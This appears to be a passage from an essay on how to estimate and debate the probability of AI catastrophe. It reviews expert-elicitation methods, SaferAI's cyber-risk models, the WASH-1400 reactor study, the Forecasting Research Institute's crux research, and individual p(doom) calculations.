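*Improving deliberation* reports that Rowe and Wright reviewed 14 studies comparing Delphi with simply averaging people's separate answers, and Delphi did better in 12. The gains can be small. The same page describes an experiment by Janet Sniezek in which groups of five students forecast a campus shop's sales. Delphi reduced the error of the group's average by 2.3%, open discussion aimed at consensus reduced it by 0.8%, and letting the group pick its best member to answer for everyone reduced it by 7.5%.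 The chosen members had been even more accurate before the discussion, which pulled them towards the group's average. The experiment had only four groups, so these figures are suggestive at most.

*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* reports that the IDEA protocol did well against prediction markets in early studies. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by researchers who helped develop IDEA, adds that the protocol helped experts predict which scientific findings would replicate. Those questions had answers within months or years. SHELF is harder to score this way because the curve the group agrees on depends partly on the facilitator and on who argues well.

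Cooke's model has the most evidence behind it and has been disputed the longest. Its premise is that few experts can state their own uncertainty correctly, so it makes sense to find out which ones can. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation*, found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 professional studies were statistically accurate.

In an early comparison of 45 studies, performance weights beat equal weights in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the comparison used the same formula and the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the results. An expert who was lucky on those questions would get a high weight, and the same luck would then make the weighting look good.

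Colson and Cooke addressed the second objection in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). They set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights had the higher combined score in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the test in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), and performance weights scored higher in 42 of 49 studies. They also shuffled answers among panel members and found that luck couldn't explain the differences between experts.

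The first objection still partly holds, because the combined score again multiplies calibration by information. Equal weights were better calibrated in the larger test, averaging 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weights scored higher overall because they gave narrower ranges. Accepting worse calibration for narrower ranges makes sense for someone who wants a usable forecast of food prices, but it makes less sense for a rare disaster, where people most need the outer edge of the range to be right.

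Much of the benefit comes from asking experts for their uncertainty and combining it properly, which doesn't require weighting them by performance. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of getting a single best estimate from a panel. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.46 times as large as combining their full probability curves with equal weights and taking the median of the result, and 1.65 times as large as doing the same with performance weights. The paper describes these as improvements of 46% and 65%, but the errors fall by 32% and 39%, so combining the full curves with equal weights achieved most of the reduction.

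Organizers can easily get that last step wrong. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts think almost certainly excludes the true value. IDEA's guidance recommends this averaging for its simplicity, although *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* calls the evidence mixed and offers code for combining whole probability curves instead.

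*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) repeats Bolger and Rowe's point that the weights are themselves uncertain and that equal weighting avoids this problem. The calibration formula also treats the seed questions as independent, so if an expert misses five related questions because they are wrong about one underlying fact, the formula counts five separate failures. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction.

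*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested groups of language models and found that equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong but became fragile when unreliable ones were added. This suggests that weighting is more useful when some models are unreliable. A public website is closer to that case because anyone can use it.

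The engineer Granger Morgan, who had run many expert elicitations, warned in a 2014 *PNAS* article that the method should not be used as a cheap substitute for research, and that on some questions nobody knows enough to make useful predictions. He also advised against combining the judgments of experts who have very different ideas of how the world works, since the average may represent nobody's view. All three warnings apply to AI risk. Soares and Thorstad gave 69% and 0.00002% for the same six premises, and a panel that included both would do better to report both estimates than to average them.

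### What a website could copy

The table sets the four procedures beside a typical AI-risk calculator. Organizers vary all of them in practice.

| | Delphi | SHELF | IDEA | Cooke's model | Typical web calculator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question definition | Organizer writes it and can revise it between rounds | Experts agree on it first | Experts comment on a draft | Analyst writes and tests it | Builder writes it and users interpret it |
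| Training | Optional | Practice question | Briefing, often with practice | Practice questions | Help text at most |
| Private first estimates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often after seeing someone else's numbers |
| Seed questions | Rare | Rare | Optional | Essential | None |
| Exchange of reasons | Anonymous, in writing | Discussion | Discussion | Optional | Usually none |
| Aggregation | Average or median | One agreed curve | Average of second answers | Weighted by performance | One user's numbers only |
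| Record of reasoning | Written reasons | Standard forms | Notes with estimates | Reasons and scores | Saved slider settings |

A programmer could close several of these gaps in a few days. The site could define each premise with examples of what counts. It could ask for a best guess, a range and reasons before showing anyone else's numbers. A week later, it could run a simple version of the Delphi method by emailing each visitor a few anonymous answers, with reasons, to the question where they differed most from other people, and inviting them to revise. Practice questions with known answers would show visitors how often their 90% ranges miss the true answer.

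Getting the right people to take part is much harder. A facilitator can notice that two experts are picturing different disasters and ask them about it, while a website has to rely on its wording. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) attribute the slow spread of formal elicitation to a shortage of examples that fit real deadlines and budgets.

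Programming cannot supply seed questions that resemble an AI catastrophe. Even ordinary seed questions take a lot of effort to write. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* describes a study of how an oyster parasite spreads. Two international specialists helped write the study's 15 seed questions and then couldn't join the panel because they knew the answers.

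Many questions about AI can be checked within a year, such as how well a new model will score on a test or how much companies will spend on computing. These questions bear on Carlsmith's first premise, the feasibility of advanced systems, and perhaps on his second, the incentives to build them. His fifth premise is about whether humanity regains control after AI has done a trillion dollars of damage, which has no precedent. Seed questions about past pandemics, wars and financial crises would test some relevant knowledge, but someone would still have to judge how similar those cases are to an AI catastrophe.

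Weighting people by their answers to the wrong seed questions could even make the result worse. If the best forecasters of AI progress tend to be enthusiastic or alarmed about AI, Cooke's formula would carry that leaning, along with their skill, into the estimate for premise 5.

### SaferAI's nine models

The research organization SaferAI has combined formal elicitation with Bayesian networks in an area where some data exist, cyberattacks by people using AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the method. For each type of attack, they calculate

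expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, if 200 groups each made 10 attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and $500,000 of damage per success, the expected damage would be $20 million a year. If AI raised all four factors by half, it would rise to about $101 million.

The modellers break the chance of success into a chain of stages, based on a public catalogue of 14 things attackers try to achieve. They include a stage only if failing at it would stop the attack, and leave it out if another stage already covers the same failure. Experts judge each stage assuming the previous one succeeded. These rules guard against two of the problems Yudkowsky sees in long chains, though experts can still adjust their estimates too little for the success of earlier stages. The modellers also stop splitting the attack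 into smaller stages when experts would start picturing different routes through the same stage, because the combined estimates might then not match any possible attack.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateurs sending fraudulent messages to espionage by governments. They first used incident records and case studies to estimate the damage without AI, and had a specialist review each model. Reviewers who see finished numbers may anchor on them, so the team tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities in a model, along with the supporting arguments. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was a single test, and smaller errors would be harder to spot.

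To estimate what AI adds, the team tied each factor to one of two sets of computer-security test problems. Experts estimated how likely attackers would be to complete a given stage if they used an AI that could solve problems up to a certain difficulty. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They followed the IDEA protocol for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, with superforecasters leading the discussion. In each round, each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability, and gave a range and reasons for every estimate. The final calculation gave the nine experts equal weight.

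For the other eight scenarios, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, supplied the AI-related estimates. The researchers described five imaginary security experts and had the model answer as each of them. A second round of estimates didn't improve the results, so they used only one round. A human specialist checked the output for implausible values.

For the ransomware scenario, the researchers had estimates from both human experts and the language model. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Even small gaps can become large when estimates are multiplied. If all three quantities in the formula were 70% too low, the expected damage would be too low by a factor of 37. In the actual comparison, the experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten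 times the model's.

The language model also made logical errors. It sometimes gave attackers less benefit from a more capable AI, although the instructions said the more capable AI could do everything the weaker one could. In two of the nine scenarios, AI at late-2025 levels appeared to reduce the total damage. The model's explanation was that unreliable tools would slow skilled attackers down, but part of the apparent reduction came from the model's ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI.

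If a hypothetical attack usually costs $1 million but has a 5% chance of costing $50 million, its average cost is $3.45 million. An estimator whose range is too narrow to include the $50 million case would put the average at $1 million, which is 71% too low.

The human experts had trouble with uncertainty too. The researchers checked whether each person gave wider ranges on questions where their best guess was far from the group's. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another. Disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, and a few very high estimates pulled the average total above the 75th percentile. For each simulated total, the software picks one expert and uses only that person's answers, which avoids the shuffling that nearly halved the average in Froolow's calculation.

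Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Their models assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders don't improve, and the setting for current AI is more than a year old. But the output is damage in dollars per year, so future records of losses can show that a model is wrong and needs revision, for example if it predicts a tenfold rise and losses stay flat.

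### The precedent from nuclear power

SaferAI borrows its approach from the nuclear industry. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a companion paper, describes the 1975 report WASH-1400 as the first systematic use of probabilities to assess reactor safety. The engineer Norman Rasmussen led the work for the US Atomic Energy Commission and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

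Earlier estimates had varied widely. The most striking example in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) is the chance of a reactor failing to shut down in an emergency. General Electric put it below 1 in 400 trillion, while other experts put it between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the probabilities of five independent 1-in-1,000 failures gives a number as small as General Electric's. The calculation is worthless if one fault can cause several of those failures, and a single defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

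The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. Its analysts traced thousands of possible accidents through diagrams of failing parts, and used records of how often pumps, pipes and valves break. They put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and said that their accident probabilities could be off by a factor of five either way. For a core melt, that means a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. The US had about 200 reactor-years of experience without a meltdown, which was too little to check the figure. Even if the risk had been 1 in 1,000 per reactor per year, there would have been an 82% chance of no meltdown in that time.

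Three years later, an official review panel concluded that the ranges were "greatly understated" (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). The panel blamed thin data, poor statistics and the difficulty of putting numbers on failures with a common cause. It couldn't tell whether the central estimates were too high or too low. Science Applications, Inc. later estimated, in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, that the average was most likely 12 times too pessimistic and the error bars 13 times too small.

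In January 1979 the NRC (1979) announced that it no longer regarded WASH-1400's figure for overall accident risk as reliable. It kept the method, and staff could still use the estimates to compare designs or rank types of accident, as long as they took the criticisms into account. The study's ranking of dangers proved more useful than its overall figure when Three Mile Island had a partial meltdown two months later. Wellock writes that WASH-1400 had already identified key weaknesses behind that accident, which restored much of its reputation.

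AI modellers have less evidence to work from than Rasmussen did. They have no failure records for most of their stages, and attackers, unlike valves, change their behaviour when defences improve. One advantage the simplest calculators have over WASH-1400 is that anyone can check a product of six numbers. Lewis and colleagues found WASH-1400's calculations so hard to follow that outside experts struggled to review them.

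## Do such models help people who disagree?

Anyone can check a product of six numbers, so two people with different results can find the inputs they disagree on and argue about those. Carlsmith hoped people would use his numbers this way, and the AI Safety Camp map automates the comparison.

A model could help two people find the source of their disagreement. To test this, researchers could have each pair write down beforehand which question divides them most. If the model identifies a different question, and settling that one brings their estimates closer together than settling the one they wrote down, they have learned something new from using it. A model could also narrow the disagreement. Researchers could compare the gap between the pair's direct estimates before the discussion and a few weeks later, although a smaller gap isn't always an improvement, since both people may have moved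 towards the same bad preset. Finally, a model could improve the quality of the argument, which researchers could test by having each person state the other's view and the other judge whether the statement was fair. All these tests need a comparison group of pairs who talk for just as long without a model.

Comparing inputs also assumes that both people accept the model's structure. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* describes putting one's own probabilities into someone else's decomposition, but adds that people often disagree because they see the world differently. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, classifies the disputed premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. Two people who define "catastrophe" differently can set the same slider 30 points apart, and evidence about AI won't resolve that difference.

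### Eight weeks of arguing

The most thorough attempt to find the questions that divide people on AI risk took place in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how FRI recruited 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in FRI's 2022 tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom FRI expected to put it above 10%.

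They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition is much narrower than what most people mean by p(doom). One participant later gave a p(doom) of 20% to 30% but put literal extinction below 5%.

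The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where each person had to summarize the other's position before they looked for cruxes together.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap shrank by about five points, almost entirely because of the concerned group, in which six members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Without a comparison group, it's hard to say whether the discussions contributed to the change.

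The participants did seem to understand one another. In a survey at the end, each side's list of the other side's best arguments mostly matched what the other side had written. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics left out one argument the concerned group had listed, that survival requires many things to go right. Soares wanted to set this chain of conditions for survival against Carlsmith's chain for catastrophe.

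Scientists who test their theories together don't always change their minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of surveyed participants in other adversarial collaborations said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

### How to score a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. FRI turned 33 of them into questions that people answered in about ten minutes each, and asked four more that took about an hour. For each question, participants gave their probability of the event and their probability of catastrophe if the event happened. FRI calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

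A question's value of information is how much its answer should reduce a person's uncertainty, on average. The standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no event with probability p is its entropy:

H(p) = −p × ln p − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

It is zero when p is 0% or 100%, and highest at 50%. If D is the disaster and C is the crux, the share of uncertainty that the crux resolves is

1 − [P(C) × H(P(D|C)) + P(not C) × H(P(D|not C))] / H(P(D))

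In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance and gives a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. The answer would reduce her uncertainty from 0.500 to an average of 0.490, or by only 2%. Even so, this would have been among the better questions for the concerned group. When FRI picked the best question for each participant, it resolved a median of 5% of the uncertainty for the concerned group and 10% for the skeptics.

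A question that informs both people doesn't necessarily bring them closer. Suppose A puts the risk at 20% and B at 2%, and both think a crux has a 50% chance of happening. If it happens, A moves to 30% and B to 3%. If it doesn't, A moves to 10% and B to 1%. The gap will be either 27 or 9 points, which averages 18, the same as now. By the law of total probability, two people who agree on how likely a crux is can't expect its answer to narrow the gap in percentage points, and the average gap will grow if one of the outcomes would reverse which of them has the higher estimate. A good crux for narrowing a disagreement is therefore one where they disagree about whether the event will happen but agree on what it would mean for the risk.

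FRI measured this separately, by estimating how much each pair of opponents would disagree after learning the answer to a question. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. Learning the answer would be expected to reduce the median pair's gap from 22.7 to 21.5 points, or by about 5%.

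The two sides disagreed about both whether METR would find those abilities and what finding them would mean. If METR found them, the median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned participant would stay at 25%. The skeptics also couldn't consistently expect to move far, because someone at 0.1% who saw a 20% chance of moving to 1% would already have to be at 0.2% or higher.

Some of the conditional forecasts look shaky. FRI asked twice about "escalating warning shots", meaning two events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant put catastrophe at 37% if this happened and 23% if it didn't. In the longer version, the figures were 17% and 23%, so warning shots now lowered the estimated risk. Both answers are defensible because, as Carlsmith noted, a disaster can raise or lower the risk. But a crux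 analysis would explain the participants' disagreement in opposite ways depending on which pair of numbers it used.

### What still divided them

The search did rule out some popular explanations. The median participant on each side wouldn't have changed their forecast at all on learning that US economic growth had averaged 4% a year until 2030, or that the government had made testing of AI systems compulsory. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. The skeptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%, so debating Carlsmith's first premise would have wasted their time.

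The skeptics and the concerned participants disagreed much more about speed than about long-term risk. The median skeptic predicted that AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant predicted 2045. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40%. A website that shows only a p(doom) for 2100 would make the two groups look further apart on long-term risk than they are.

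The remaining disagreement was partly about which kinds of argument to trust. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The skeptics also put less weight on theoretical arguments with several steps, which makes it harder to settle the disagreement with a chain of six premises.

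Each side's most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster's estimate would reach 5%, and the concerned group's was whether three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The researchers' opinions wouldn't move the median skeptic at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would mostly treat such changes of mind as a sign that new evidence had appeared. If so, each side can learn from these questions whom the other trusts, but not what evidence to look for.

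FRI chose participants because they disagreed, and Open Philanthropy funded the project and recommended participants. The participants judged cruxes one at a time and never filled in a complete tree together. The project is therefore good evidence that single near-term questions explain little of this dispute, but only indirect evidence about interactive probability models.

### Trees made from interviews

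In a related project, FRI tried to find better questions by interviewing people about how AI could lead to disaster. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. They then named an event, at least 10% likely, that would change this estimate a lot, then a later event that would change it again if the first had happened, and so on.

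The result is a conditional tree, a simple Bayesian network in which each event multiplies the probability of the final outcome by some factor. In the researchers' example, someone starts with a 10% chance of infection. Being vaccinated halves it to 5%, and being exposed then multiplies it by 3.5, to 17.5%. Interviewees learned the method in about ten minutes.

The team wrote 75 questions from the interviews, and eight superforecasters rated how informative they were. The superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 interview questions in this comparison were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The most informative question overall, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet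 an ineffective response, resolved 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

This is encouraging for anyone building a calculator, because it suggests that the choice of questions matters and that a structured interview improves it. But forecasting websites choose questions that are interesting in themselves, so they weren't trying to find the ones that would most change people's forecasts. The ratings also measure only how far people expect to change their forecasts, and people spent no more than a minute on each question. FRI can follow up in 2030 to see whether their forecasts do change. The experts preferred questions about whether alignment works, while the superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, so even a well-made tree may suit one side better.

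### The oil platforms

Supporters of modelling have a much more encouraging example in a dispute over 27 oil and gas platforms off southern California. The leases required the owners to remove the platforms completely, at a cost of more than $1 billion. But fish and other marine life had settled on the underwater structures, and some groups wanted to cut the platforms off 85 feet below the surface and leave the rest as artificial reefs.

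Henrion, Bernstein and Swamy built a model for a study the state requested, and they describe it in *A Multi-Attribute Decision Analysis for Decommissioning Offshore Oil and Gas Platforms* (2015). It scored both options on eight objectives, including cost, fish production, air pollution and strict compliance with the leases. Users set a weight for each objective, and the model added up the weighted scores. Some groups ran it themselves, and others discussed its results in workshops.

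For the largest platform, the reef option ranked first unless a user gave strict compliance a very high weight. No other single weight could reverse the result. Uncertainty about the cost of removal, the largest technical unknown, affected the result less than seven of the eight weights did. People who had been arguing about fish, pollution and money could see that the choice depended mainly on how much they cared about holding oil companies to their contracts.

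According to the article that put Carlsmith's premises into Analytica, 20 of the 22 organizations involved in the oil platform decision ended up agreeing on the same plan. In 2010 California passed a law, almost unanimously, allowing platforms to be turned into reefs. The platform model also runs on Analytica, and Henrion, who describes the case in *Rigs to reefs a win-win for stakeholders* (2015), was writing as chief executive of the company that sells the software. Neither account compares the outcome with what the same groups would have done with an ordinary report and the same workshops.

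Several features of the dispute also made agreement easier. Engineers could estimate costs from platforms already removed in the Gulf of Mexico, and biologists could study the fish. The reef option was both cheaper and better for most environmental goals. The proposal also gave environmental groups a new benefit, since at least 55% of the savings would go to an ocean conservation fund. That money probably helped people accept the bargain the model may have revealed.

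The agreement did not bind everyone, either. In December 2023 a federal agency recommended fully removing 23 platforms in federal waters. *Oil Platforms' Removal?*, an opinion piece in Montecito Journal in favour of the reefs, criticizes the recommendation.

The groups had to agree on what to do, which didn't require agreeing on every number. Most AI-risk calculators give only a probability, with no options to choose between. If they compared policies, some disagreements might matter less. One of FRI's skeptics thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. A model that showed which policies were worth having at both 1% and 25% would help people who hold those estimates more than another attempt to move them to 10%.

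### Argument maps and climate simulators

Diagrams can improve how people argue even without probabilities. In 2018 Simon Cullen and colleagues reported on a 12-week university seminar in which students used software to map the arguments in philosophy papers. The students' scores on a standard test of logical reasoning improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than those of a comparison group. Graders who didn't know which students had taken the seminar also rated their essays 0.87 standard deviations higher.

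The effects are large, but the researchers didn't randomly assign students to the seminar, and those who took it also received individual feedback every week. The seminar taught a skill over three months, while a visitor to an AI-risk site usually spends ten minutes with a finished diagram. The study also measured how well students understood arguments, not whether people who disagreed came closer to agreement.

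Public climate simulators are more like the calculators, since users change policies and immediately see a new forecast. In World Climate, participants play national delegations, negotiate emission cuts and enter them into a simulator that calculates the warming. In a 2018 study, Juliette Rooney-Varga and colleagues surveyed 2,042 participants in eight countries before and after the game. Afterwards, participants knew more about climate change, felt more urgency and were more willing to act. Americans who opposed government regulation of markets gained as much as the others, which is promising for a subject on which people disagree.

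Players' answers after the game were compared with their own answers before it, so the simulator's effect can't be separated from the effects of the role-play and the discussion. A climate simulator also includes physics, so someone who expects a small emissions cut to stop the warming learns that it won't. An AI-risk calculator can show users only the consequences of their own guesses, so two people who disagree about the facts can learn less from it.

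### The Doom Train

The podcast host Liron Shapira, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 50%, uses a list of 11 claims that he calls the Doom Train. Anyone who doesn't expect doom should be able to say which claim they accept, and so where they get off. Liam Robins, a mathematics student, put a probability on nearly all of them. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, gave these answers:

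| Claim | Chance that it's true |
| --- | --- |
| AI won't outperform humans at all important mental tasks by 2040 | 15% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% |
| People will identify and stop a misaligned AI | 20% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% |
| Aligning superintelligent AI is a solvable problem | 20% |
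| If people solve it, the future will be good | 80% |
| A misaligned superintelligence will spare humanity | 1% |

He treated one of the other two claims as a repeat and the other as mostly irrelevant. His flowchart gave a 30.63% chance of doom. The claim about life after alignment belongs on a separate branch, so it would be a mistake to multiply the chances that all nine claims are false, which would have given only 3.7%.

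A two-branch arrangement nearly reproduces his figure. Superintelligence arrives in 84% of futures. It is misaligned in 28% of those (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8), and a misaligned one causes doom 78% of the time, which contributes 18.5 points. In the other 72% of futures with superintelligence, things still go badly 20% of the time, which adds 12.1 points for a total of 30.6%.

If the flowchart worked that way, two-fifths of Robins's 30.6% risk came from worlds with aligned AI. He gave those worlds an 80% chance of a "utopian future", so the remaining 20% could include futures that are merely disappointing. Yet he described his final figure as the chance that everyone would be dead. If he had counted only half of the non-utopian futures with aligned AI as doom, that figure would have been 24.5%.

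He left the inputs unchanged and multiplied the total by three factors. He used 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters were unworried, and 0.6 because AI developers and officials didn't act as if they expected doom. Their product is 0.09, which reduced the total from 30.63% to 2.76%. He later corrected the 30.63% to about 37.5%, which he said seemed far too high, and the same factors reduced that to 3.38%.

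Robins called these numbers Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds, not the probability. Multiplying the odds turns 37.5% into 5.1%. The factors probably also overlap, because superforecasters already take failed predictions of doom into account. His evidence about superforecasters was the 0.12% figure from FRI's adversarial collaboration, which recruited its skeptics because their estimates were low.

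By August 2026, Robins had changed his mind about the adjustment. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, raised the flowchart's figure to 42.22% and dropped two of the factors. He kept the superforecasters, whose latest median was a 0.88% chance by 2050 of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity, and gave them a weight of 60%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

If Robins had kept the old factors, the new flowchart figure would have given 3.8%, so nearly all of the increase came from the adjustment, as he acknowledges. He also calls the weight largely arbitrary and notes that he could have combined the numbers on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the log-odds with the same weights gives 4.9%.

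### When to overrule a model

Robins was right not to accept 37.5% just because a flowchart produced it. Direct estimates and the opinions of people with good forecasting records are also evidence. If a model's total looks absurd, the model may have a wrong input or lack a branch. Overruling the model makes sense when someone can name the missing consideration and would have applied the same correction to a total they liked.

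Robins's first adjustment wouldn't easily pass that test. Before writing the essay, he believed the answer was between 1% and 5%. A combined factor of 0.09 would have brought any flowchart total from 11% to 56% into that range. One commenter noticed that even a total of 100% would have come out at 9%. Robins himself warned readers that a long argument for what its author already believed is a red flag.

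A model's influence on a person can be estimated by dividing the change in their estimate by the gap between their starting estimate and the model's. Robins started at 3%, the middle of his range, and moved to 3.38% when the flowchart gave 37.5%. He moved about 1% of the way, so the nine probabilities had almost no effect on his answer. In 2026 he gave the flowchart an explicit weight of 40%, and changes to its inputs now noticeably affect his answer. Choosing the weight before seeing the total can keep a person from disregarding the model's result.

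Conversation may have moved Robins more than the first calculation did. In a live debate in July 2025, he and Shapira went through the Doom Train, and Robins's estimate rose from 3% to 8%, according to Shapira in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. But this is one conversation, described by the person who was trying to persuade him, and in his 2026 essay Robins measures his change of mind from 3.38%, not 8%.

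The adjustment also obscured what the two men disagreed about. Robins's flowchart gave 37.5%, not far from Shapira's 50%, but his final estimate was 3.38%. Comparing their answers claim by claim could have explained at most the 12.5 points between the first two numbers. The other 34 points came from how far Robins deferred to forecasters, developers and the historical record, which none of the claims in the Doom Train covers.

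## Can the calibration of these estimates be tested?

Robins gave superforecasters 60% of the weight in his latest estimate because of their good forecasting records. Those records come from questions that were resolved within months or a few years. Nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction or can build one in time for it to be useful.

Harford explains that the usual way to check forecasts is to define the event precisely, set a deadline and wait. No one could score a forecast of human extinction if it came true, and survival would give little evidence about which estimate was better. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2100 a 1% chance and another gives it 20%. Survival is only 0.99 / 0.80 = 1.24 times as likely under the first estimate as under the second. If humanity survives, someone who trusted the two equally in 2026 should be just 55% sure in 2101 that the first estimate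 was right.

Researchers can score some of the inputs, such as forecasts of AI test results or cybercrime losses, within a year or two. They can't do this for Carlsmith's fifth premise, that AI's power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.

### How many questions it takes

Even for short-term questions, checking calibration (the match between probabilities and outcomes) takes a lot of data. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to many events, and we want to know whether such events happen 5% of the time or 10% of the time. If p₀ is the stated probability and p₁ is the rate we suspect, the number of questions needed is roughly

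n = [(1.64 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The constants 1.64 and 0.84 come from the bell curve. They allow a 5% chance of wrongly judging a good forecaster to be miscalibrated and a 20% chance of missing a bad one. Testing whether events forecast at 5% actually happen 10% of the time takes about 150 questions. On average, 7.5 of those events would happen if the forecasts were right, and 15 if the true rate were 10%.

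| Stated probability | Suspected true rate | Questions needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 10% | about 150 |
| 1% | 2% | about 800 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 8,000 |

Large errors are easier to catch. About 30 questions are enough, by exact calculation, to tell a true probability of 1% from one of 10%.

All these figures assume that the questions are unrelated, which is rarely true of questions about AI. If AI improves faster than people expect, many forecasts go wrong at once. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of just 0.05, 150 questions carry about as much information as 18 independent ones, and adding more questions would never raise that number above 20.

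### The persuasion tournament

The best data so far come from FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October, superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, discussed their reasoning with teammates and revised their forecasts. FRI awarded prizes for both accuracy and good written explanations.

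Accuracy prizes don't work for questions about 2100, so FRI used reciprocal scoring for them, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. The idea is that careful people who look for the truth will reach similar answers, so the truth becomes the best guess about what others will say. The method's inventors found that it worked as well as ordinary scoring on some questions with checkable answers, including the effects of Covid-19 policies. But someone can also score well by predicting an error that the whole group shares.

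The participants still disagreed after months of discussion. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or lower.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and FRI scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four were about AI. Three of these concerned scores on standard tests (MATH for mathematics, MMLU for general knowledge and QuALITY for reading long texts), and one asked when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what actually happened:

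| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
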